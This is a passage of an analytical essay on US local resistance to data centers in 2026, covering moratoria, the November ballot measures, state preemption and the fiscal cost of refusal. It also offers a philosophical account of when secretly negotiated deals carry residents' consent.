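| Projects | Number | Started building by October 2026 | Adjusted difference from other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | – |
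| Early restriction | 110 | 18 (16%) | 7.9 points lower |
| Of these, opposition recorded before the restriction | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.4 points lower |
| Of these, no earlier opposition recorded | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.2 points lower |

The raw gap of 31 points shrinks to 7.9 largely because 86 of the 110 projects were announced in 2026 and had at most ten months to start. The 95 percent interval for the smaller gap runs from 16.8 points lower to 2 points higher, so the data are compatible with no effect.

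Miklian expected the largest gap where residents had organized before the vote and found the opposite. This may be because a permit application gives residents something definite to organize against, but a moratorium that covers only new applications doesn't apply to a project that has already filed one. In March 2026 the council of Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously paused new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for 180 days, but left two projects already in permitting under the old rules. Independence, Missouri, also exempted the data center it was already reviewing. These moratoria strengthen the host's bargaining position with later applicants, but not with the firms whose projects prompted them.

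The 20-point gap is statistically clearer but fragile. Only one of the 39 projects had started, and each further start found among them would shrink the gap by about two and a half points. "No earlier opposition" means only that four databases of protests and campaigns had recorded none.

The study matches projects and restrictions by county, which weakens the comparison more broadly. A project outside a city's limits can therefore count as restricted by that city's moratorium, and the exempted project in Independence also counts as restricted. Developers cancelled 24 restricted projects, but ten of those cancellations are dated before the restriction. Miklian concludes that residents are more likely to succeed if they act within six months of an announcement. The study provides good evidence that governments tend to act in that period, but not that acting then stops more projects than acting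 later.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

Voters gave a much clearer answer when officials or petitioners asked them directly. Miklian found 42 ballot questions about data centers in eight states on November 3, and the restrictive side won all of them, with a median of 77 percent of the vote. Voters approved all 26 binding bans, moratoria and conditions on developers. They rejected all six binding permissions or project arrangements, and seven advisory questions in which a yes vote meant support for development. They approved the other three, which were advisory questions in favor of restrictions.

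Opposition crossed party lines. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77 percent of the two-party vote in 2024, 80 percent supported the restrictive position. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 65 percent, 82 percent did.

Other counts of the ballot measures differ. CNBC found 41 local measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ballotpedia's summary, *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), also counts 41 and reports that the restrictive side won 40. *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a consultancy's count of 45, in which the restrictive side likewise lost only in Harwood, North Dakota.

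The difference seems to come mainly from Miklian counting only questions specific to data centers. Ballotpedia's list includes two broader measures. Harwood's covered large developments in general, and one in Janesville, Wisconsin, covered any development worth more than $450 million on a former General Motors site. Removing those two takes North Dakota and Wisconsin off Ballotpedia's list and leaves 39 questions in eight states, so Miklian's 42 would have to include three that Ballotpedia left out.

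Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected by 325 to 105 a measure that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. The measure would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital is already building there, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, said that it would also have applied to other businesses and that a city of Harwood's size could not afford it. Mike Swartz, who led the campaign for it, said residents had learned of the data center about three weeks before construction began. The mayor had signed an NDA with the developer that July. Supporters of the measure blame its defeat largely on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center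 vote* (2026).

The places that voted do not represent the country as a whole. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. In Wilmington, Ohio, which had four of the measures, residents filed 1,529 signatures to overturn the rezoning for a $6 billion data center, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. But the advisory questions that invited support also failed, and in a poll that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

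### Votes that limit what officials can offer

Some measures let a city host a data center but restrict the subsidies it can offer. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reported that Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Oracle's campus is under construction, voted in April 2026 on whether residents must approve any tax increment district over $10 million. The measure passed with 66 percent of the vote. Firms can still build there without a large subsidy, but the council can't promise one on its own, which gives it a good reason to refuse to match a rival city's offer.

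Janesville's measure, which passed with 63 percent after a failed data center proposal for the site, requires a referendum on the development itself. Business groups campaigned against it, and after the vote the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce warned that such uncertainty "can cause investment to move elsewhere" (Schulz 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*). This is close to an exit threat to voters, and it did not sway most of them. Still, the margin was smaller than in most of Miklian's votes. The warning may have persuaded some people, or they may have disliked a rule that also covers factories and housing. The site has stood vacant for years and needs about $30 million of environmental cleanup, so Janesville has more to lose from deterring developers than a town with open farmland.

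Monterey Park, California, went further in June 2026, when 86 percent of its voters approved the first data center ban that any American city had adopted by ballot. The developer had withdrawn in March and stayed out of the campaign, and the measure had no formal opposition, according to Governing. The vote kept other developers from taking its place. Amy Wong, a co-founder of a local group that supported the ban, said its advantage was that a future council could not overturn it, even if developers paid to elect friendly candidates.

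### When a state or a court decides instead

Local governments can refuse data centers only as long as state law allows it, because a state can limit what they may decide (preemption). In June 2026, San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers, making them ineligible under its zoning laws over fears about water and energy. State senator Paul Bettencourt promised a legal challenge (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*).

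State legislatures have overridden local zoning to get more housing built, but Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to do the same for data centers, which are so unpopular. That seems right for now, since state legislators need the votes of the people who have been passing these bans. The federal government can get around local zoning without a new state law by offering federal land, which county zoning generally doesn't govern. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make suitable federal land available for data centers.

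Existing law can be enough to defeat opponents. Saline Township's board refused a rezoning, then gave way when the developer sued. In Frederick County, Maryland, residents wanted a referendum in November 2026 to cancel a 2,614-acre zone that the county council had approved for data centers. Maryland's Supreme Court blocked it, ruling that zoning ordinances are not subject to referendums and that the ballot question was unclear in any case. The council therefore kept its power to bargain, and the county has since signed its agreement with the developer.

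States can also override a host that wants a data center. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, created the first statewide moratorium on data center permits by executive order. A statewide pause stops a firm from playing one county off against another, but it also binds counties that would have welcomed the revenue. Other governors and legislatures have hesitated to follow, although by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centers (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). *From New York to Texas, states should respect local control* (KOTA, 2026), an opinion piece carried by a South Dakota radio station, objects to states overriding local governments, whether to block data centers or to allow them.

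### What a refusal costs

DeForest, Wisconsin, a village of 12,000, had already negotiated terms when it refused a data center, so what it gave up is unusually clear. The developer, QTS, had agreed that its $12 billion campus would have a taxable value of at least $1.2 billion, worth about $12 million a year to the village, its schools and other taxing bodies. That is about $1,000 a year for each resident, though bodies that serve a wider area would have shared the money. The agreement also promised tens of millions of dollars for the Yahara River, affordable housing and other needs, along with protections for neighbors and electricity customers. Tyler Byrnes of the Wisconsin Policy Forum, a research group, said other development agreements don't have such terms (Kertscher 2026, *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project*).

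Opposition may have helped the village get these terms, since QTS was by then negotiating with a board under pressure from its voters, but the same opposition then ended the deal. In January 2026, a day after Wisconsin Watch reported how long the village had kept the project quiet, officials announced that the project was "no longer viable." Kertscher attributes the opposition to objections to data centers in general, misinformation and anger about the secrecy. The village might have kept the deal if it had told residents earlier, but some would have opposed the project however much it paid and were willing to give up the $12 million a year.

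The KOTA piece compares towns that adopt moratoria to those that turned away railroads in the 19th century, which exaggerates the loss. A town without a railroad had trouble shipping its goods, but a town can use every service data centers provide without hosting one. It does lose tax revenue, construction work and a small number of permanent jobs, which may still be a lot for a town with a shrinking tax base.

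Refusal can also push a data center into another county, where residents get the noise and the demand for power and water and may be less able to object. Research that Miklian cites finds that homeowners with time to attend hearings have outsized influence on land-use decisions. By the month a project first appeared in Miklian's records, journalists had reported on it in 60 percent of counties with at least three news outlets and in 40 percent of counties with fewer. But counties with and without such coverage then adopted restrictions at about the same rate, 11 of 82 and 10 of 82. Nobody has yet traced where refused projects go, so the claim that they end up in poorer or less organized places is plausible but untested. Some of those places have long been objecting. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the November votes with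 a fight that Black environmental organizers had waged for years.

A refusal can help the next host as well as burden it. In the two-county example, county A had to pay 90 to win the project from county B. If B bans data centers, the firm can earn nothing there, and A can win without paying anything unless a third county bids. A would know about the ban because it would be public. Every public refusal should improve the terms available to counties that still want a data center, if their officials notice and have the skill to ask for more.

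## What would count as the public's consent

A public body can commit residents to a data center deal that they never agreed to. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two meanings of informed consent in medicine. A patient may authorize a treatment freely, understanding what it involves, or may only have satisfied the rules that make consent legally effective, for example by signing the right form. Similarly, a county board's lawful vote can bind the county to a deal that residents have never seen, but the vote doesn't show that they agreed to it.

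### What consent is not

Consultation means asking people for their views, and it can end in a decision they reject. Norway's Supreme Court cited the participation of the Sami Parliament, which represents an indigenous people, in support of a ruling, although the parliament had not consented. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), worried that using participation this way could discourage people from taking part. A resident who opposes a data center at a hearing would have a similar complaint if officials approved it and later cited the hearing as a sign of public agreement.

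People can receive compensation for a burden they never agreed to bear. An offer of compensation made in advance can be a good reason to consent, but they must still be free to turn it down.

Acquiescence is the absence of objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, silence can amount to consent where a convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient lets a nurse approach with a syringe. Beaver Dam's residents did not object to Meta's data center in 2024 because they did not know about it.

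A person can support a project, in the sense of wanting it, without having consented to it. Shannon McManus, the Rapides Parish resident who livestreamed the angry town hall, told a reporter that "we have to have these things" and hoped the jobs would come, but he complained that the information should have been available before officials decided. Someone who loses a fair vote may also accept the result without supporting the project.

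### Five conditions

Research on medical ethics, land rights and unwanted facilities, such as landfills and prisons, offers conditions for valid consent. The land-rights standard, "free, prior and informed consent", protects a collective right of indigenous peoples, based on self-determination and a history of dispossession. A Wisconsin city can't claim that right, but the standard is still a useful account of how a whole community can agree to something.

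Of the tests medical law has used for what a doctor must disclose, the most useful here is what a reasonable patient would want to know. A reasonable resident would want to know a data center's size, power and water use, noise and tax break, and who has to keep the promises. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples also calls for disclosing how reversible a project is. It requires consent to each relevant aspect, so a general yes that doesn't mention later phases is not enough. Under that rule, consent to two phases in Cedar Rapids would not have covered the seven that the council later allowed.

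**Understanding.** Few residents will read a development agreement, so requiring all of them to understand it would rule out consent to almost anything. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that a patient's consent can be valid even if the patient doesn't understand everything the doctor ought to disclose. For a town's consent, it seems enough that residents have a fair chance to understand the agreement. That chance depends partly on the town's resources, and the UN body asks for communities to have the resources to meet technical challenges without losing their independence.

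The public's consent would require a real option to refuse. Laws and Susskind (1991), in *Changing Perspectives on the Facility Siting Process*, describe a common strategy called "decide-announce-defend". An agency and its experts choose a site in private, announce it as the best technical answer, and defend it against objectors. Impact studies usually come after the choice and justify it. Residents can speak at every hearing and still have no chance to change the outcome.

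*The Facility Siting Credo*, a set of guidelines from the 1990 National Workshop on Facility Siting, a meeting of researchers and officials, recommends asking communities to volunteer. Under these guidelines, showing interest should not commit a community, and a binding referendum may help make the final decision legitimate. When Alberta invited communities to host a hazardous waste plant, more than six showed interest. In the one chosen, 79 percent voted in favor, and a losing community placed a newspaper advertisement saying it should have won.

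The guidelines also suggest letting volunteers compete, which helps explain why consent and good terms are separate questions. If several towns want a data center, the winner may clearly have consented, but competition will tend to lower what it gets, as it did for county A in the auction.

**Freedom from undue pressure.** Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make people seriously worse off than they are, or should be, unless they consent. By this definition, a firm's threat to build elsewhere is not coercion, because the host has no right to the project and is left where it started. But if the firm lies about its alternatives, it deceives the host about a material fact, so the consent doesn't meet the disclosure condition. A generous offer isn't coercion either, though residents may call it a bribe. The National Workshop on Facility Siting advises developers to avoid that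 charge by first establishing a need for the facility and by promising benefits to everyone.

Someone must have the authority to consent for the community. American law usually establishes who can sign an agreement, but the signer may not represent everyone affected, such as customers of the same utility in the next county.

### The argument against secret deals

The case that secretly negotiated deals lack consent has two premises and a conclusion:

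1. A community consents to a deal only if its members had a fair chance to learn the material terms before the decision that committed them.
2. In many data center deals, residents learn those terms only after that decision.
3. In those deals, therefore, official approval does not carry the residents' consent.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Under the first premise, residents must know and understand the terms while they can still refuse, because terms they learn too late can't affect their answer. This condition is hard to apply because a data center deal may involve several commitments, such as a predevelopment agreement, a tax district and a rezoning. Each can make the next one harder to refuse, so a public hearing on the last of them may come too late. In Beaver Dam, the council had voted on the predevelopment agreement and the tax district before anyone announced a possible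 data center.

The second premise is about how often this happens, and nobody has counted. Miklian found 15 counties where journalists reported the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or meeting on a data center. The median notice was 12 days, and residents took part in 11 of the counties. Reporters covered the issue in these counties, so residents elsewhere may have had less notice. Residents can also know the date of a meeting without knowing the terms of the deal. But the premise isn't true of every deal, because residents of Saline Township knew about the project before their board first voted.

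A deal made without the public's consent may still be lawful and good for the town, and residents might have accepted it if officials had asked. Some people justify treating an unconscious patient because most patients would agree and nothing suggests that this one would not. That reasoning is hard to apply to data centers after November 2026, when the side favoring restrictions won all 42 ballot questions that Miklian counted.

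### Why timing matters

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The managers of large firms generally got the rules they wanted. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), he summarizes the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Salience is how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other issues.

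Culpepper calls politics on low-salience issues "quiet politics". *Quiet politics* (2011), Understanding Society's review of the book, explains that when voters aren't watching, legislators and reporters defer to managers' expertise, and managers help write the rules by serving on committees. In 1997, a Dutch committee chaired by a former chief executive and with no union members made 40 voluntary recommendations, which companies essentially ignored. This suited the managers, whose priority was keeping their defenses against takeovers. These methods work much less well when the public starts to care, as it did about executive pay.

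Dutch voters could have followed the takeover rules but mostly didn't, whereas Beaver Dam's residents could not have followed the negotiation there, because an NDA kept its existence secret. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a set of articles on Culpepper's idea, argues that an issue's salience is socially constructed, not fixed. Firms can keep it low by using code names and shell companies.

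If Culpepper is right, the firm has the most influence while the terms are being settled, and the public notices when there is less left to decide. Miklian makes the same point about news coverage. Residents can question a tax agreement if reporters cover it before the vote, but if the coverage comes afterward, they can only hold officials responsible for it.

The evidence that early attention helps is mixed. Miklian found that 22 of 95 counties with verified news coverage of the project had recorded citizen action by the month of the announcement, compared with 9 of 96 counties without it. But the two groups then adopted restrictions at about the same rate. Early coverage may help people organize without changing what officials do, or reporters may be more common in places that already have active residents.

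Attention can also fail to inform people. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes populist politics as "high-volume, low-content" and argues that media coverage can check business only if people get the same news. Misinformation was one cause of the opposition that ended the QTS project in DeForest. A crowded hearing lets residents refuse a project, but it doesn't necessarily help them understand it.

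### Objections

**Elected officials consent on the public's behalf.** Representative government depends on this. Governments change traffic rules without every driver's approval, even though a change may affect who gets hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that public policy often needs no individual consent. Residents elect a council partly so that they don't have to read contracts themselves. On this view, democracy doesn't entitle them to a personal say on a single deal.

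This is a good reason to think that a lawful vote can be legitimate even if many residents dislike the result. But an election gives officials authority, which is only one of the five conditions. Officials who haven't seen the terms can't give informed consent for anyone, and in the New Mexico county described earlier, an NDA kept information from elected officials. If officials know the terms but have promised the firm to keep them secret, residents can't check what their representatives do for them. Patients may ask a doctor to decide for them, but residents who don't know about a project haven't asked officials to decide on it for them. In these cases, calling the council's approval the residents' consent is an overstatement.

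**Secrecy during the talks is harmless if the terms are published before the vote.** Union negotiators often bargain in private, then give members the text and let them vote, and few people would say the members had not consented. Private talks also let each side make offers it may later withdraw. This could get a host better terms, and residents would still make the final decision.

This objection succeeds when two conditions hold, and it shows that the argument is really against late disclosure. Residents must have enough time to study the terms, which is why Pima County's 90 days are better than 12, and the governing body must still be able to say no without breaking an earlier agreement. Those conditions are harder to meet when officials approve a deal in pieces. A union would have the same problem if its leaders signed away half the contract before the members saw it.

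Officials who have negotiated for a year may also be unwilling to change anything. Laws and Susskind describe this as the "defend" stage. The land-rights standard therefore asks for involvement from the design stage, so that a community can propose something different. Residents who vote only on a finished text can consent to it without having had any influence over its terms.

**Later elections ratify the deal.** Voters can remove officials who made a bad bargain, and officials know this when they negotiate. If voters have two years to examine a deal and then re-elect the people who signed it, the public seems to have agreed to it.

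An election rarely lets voters cancel the deal. El Paso's rebates can run for 25 years and DeKalb's agreement protects its developers from later local rules, so a new council would inherit these commitments. Voters also judge a mayor on many things at once. Their vote could count as consent to a deal only if they knew its terms and could still reject it, for example through an early exit clause. Otherwise, the election would just hold officials accountable for making it.

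The land-rights standard goes further and requires consent to be "ongoing", with chances to review and renew it. Few firms would spend billions of dollars on a building if the host could withdraw permission at any time. Votes and contracts usually bind people even if they change their minds, so a host's consent can be valid without being revocable.

**Hearings and referendums give homeowners too much weight, as mentioned earlier, and ignore people elsewhere who benefit.** Miklian cites research showing that people who speak at data center meetings tend to be less supportive than local officials. The people who would use the computing are spread across the world and have no vote in the county. If every community could refuse, useful projects might never get built. *Hazardous Waste Facility Siting*, a chapter published by the National Academies, argues that society's well-being requires some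 people to bear risks for others, so siting can't be entirely voluntary.

The first part of this objection applies more to hearings than to referendums, where a renter's vote counts as much as a homeowner's. The restrictive side received at least 60 percent of the vote in every contest Miklian counted, which is hard to attribute to homeowners alone. Referendums can still underrepresent people who don't vote. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because it excludes renters as well as homeowners while the landowners selling the site remain involved.

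The benefit to outsiders may justify overriding a county, but that justification should not be presented as local consent. The National Academies chapter itself recommends that siting be as voluntary as reasonably achievable and that the developer prove the site suitable. It also concerns waste that already exists or will be produced. Laws and Susskind would begin any siting process by asking whether the facility is needed, and a firm that could build in several places has not shown that it needs this site.

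### Four deals

The table applies the conditions to four deals from earlier sections. "None reported" means no public account describes undue pressure, though there may have been some.

| Condition | Rapides Parish | West Feliciana Parish | Saline Township | Port Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure before the decision | No | Full terms public, but timing unclear | Project yes, eventual value no | Disputed |
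| Chance to understand | No | Yes, once published | Partial | Unclear |
| Real option to refuse | For the board, not residents | For the parish, unclear for residents | Board refused, then settled | Unclear for this project |
| Freedom from undue pressure | None reported | None reported | Disputed | None reported |
| Authority to decide | Yes, a state-created board | Yes | Yes, though limited by the settlement | Yes |

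The Rapides Parish case clearly does not meet the standard for public consent. Residents could not learn the terms before the vote, and they could not read the environmental study even afterward. In an NPR interview republished by Michigan Public, Ralph Hennessy, the board's director, described the critics at the town hall as a "vocal minority". He may be right that they were a minority, but the other residents had not seen the terms either, so their silence was at most acquiescence.

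West Feliciana comes closest to meeting all five conditions. Residents can read the full terms. Their continuing objections don't count against consent, because consent doesn't require support. It is unclear whether they could read the terms before the parish signed. If they could, and the parish was still free to refuse, there is a good case that its approval counts as their consent. If the terms were released only after signing, the timing was no better than in Rapides.

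Saline Township came closer than Rapides to meeting the disclosure condition, since residents knew of the project and their board rejected it. It is less clear that the board's later approval counts as consent, because the developer had sued the township. Whether the lawsuit was undue pressure depends on whether the township's zoning was lawful. If the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land, the suit would only have made it do what the law required. If the zoning was lawful, the developer used the cost and risk of litigation to make the township give up a decision it was entitled to make. The case settled, so no court decided whether the zoning was lawful.

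A person with no good options can still make a valid choice, such as taking an unpleasant drug to stay alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the view that a lack of options undermines consent only if the person making the offer unfairly removed the alternatives. Whether that happened here again depends on the merits of the lawsuit. The board may have been sensible to settle, but its vote is poor evidence that residents agreed to the data center. The project's official value also rose ninefold afterward, so even willing consent to the original plan would not clearly have covered the tax break on the larger one.

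Port Washington told reporters that it had signed no NDA, but that doesn't show residents knew the terms in time. Those who tried to recall the mayor thought the city had been secretive. In April 2026, voters gained power over large tax districts, which lets them refuse future subsidies, but their vote neither approved nor rejected the Oracle campus already under construction.

### Whether a land-use vote can express consent to AI

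People consent to an act as they understand it. A patient who agrees to a blood test has not agreed to an injection. Similarly, a town that rezones a field for a data center has not agreed to everything the tenant might compute there. Residents may not know the tenant's name, let alone whether it will train AI models or store photographs. Residents who dislike AI might still approve a data center for the tax revenue, and those who use AI every day might reject one.

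Much of the evidence suggests that people are answering the question about land. In the Reddit study by Koyama and colleagues, 43 percent of the opposing posts were mainly about water, power and other resources, and 34 percent about secrecy and the choice of sites. Another 13 percent expressed political opposition to data centers, and 8 percent were about who pays and who is accountable. None of the four groups was about AI itself. In Boyce, the town nearest the Rapides project, a beekeeper worried about his utility bills and a pastor asked how the data center would affect the community, while McManus accepted the technology but objected to the secrecy.

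But the Reddit groups partly reflect how the researchers defined opposition. They instructed the AI model that sorted the posts to count a post as opposed if it raised concerns about resources, costs or health. They then grouped the model's one- or two-sentence explanations instead of the posts, and this could have hidden objections to AI. They also searched only for posts about data centers, so they left out people who discussed AI without mentioning the buildings.

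Some opponents do have AI in mind. Posts in the political group called for a national pause in construction to "give democracy a chance to catch up", and one commenter complained that people can no longer opt out of AI when they search, shop or work. Miklian describes data centers as lightning rods for critics of AI companies. A local ballot question may be the closest that someone who objects to AI can get to voting on it.

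The result doesn't show which of these motives voters had, because a vote against a rezoning counts the same whether the voter fears a higher water bill or a more powerful AI. The November questions concerned bans, moratoria, rezonings and development terms. Finding out what voters meant would require asking the same people separately about the site and about AI.

Even a clear local answer about AI would not fully meet the condition of authority. A county can decide what gets built on its land, but an AI model trained there will affect people everywhere, and the county can't consent for them. Its refusal can't protect them either, since the firm may train the same model elsewhere.
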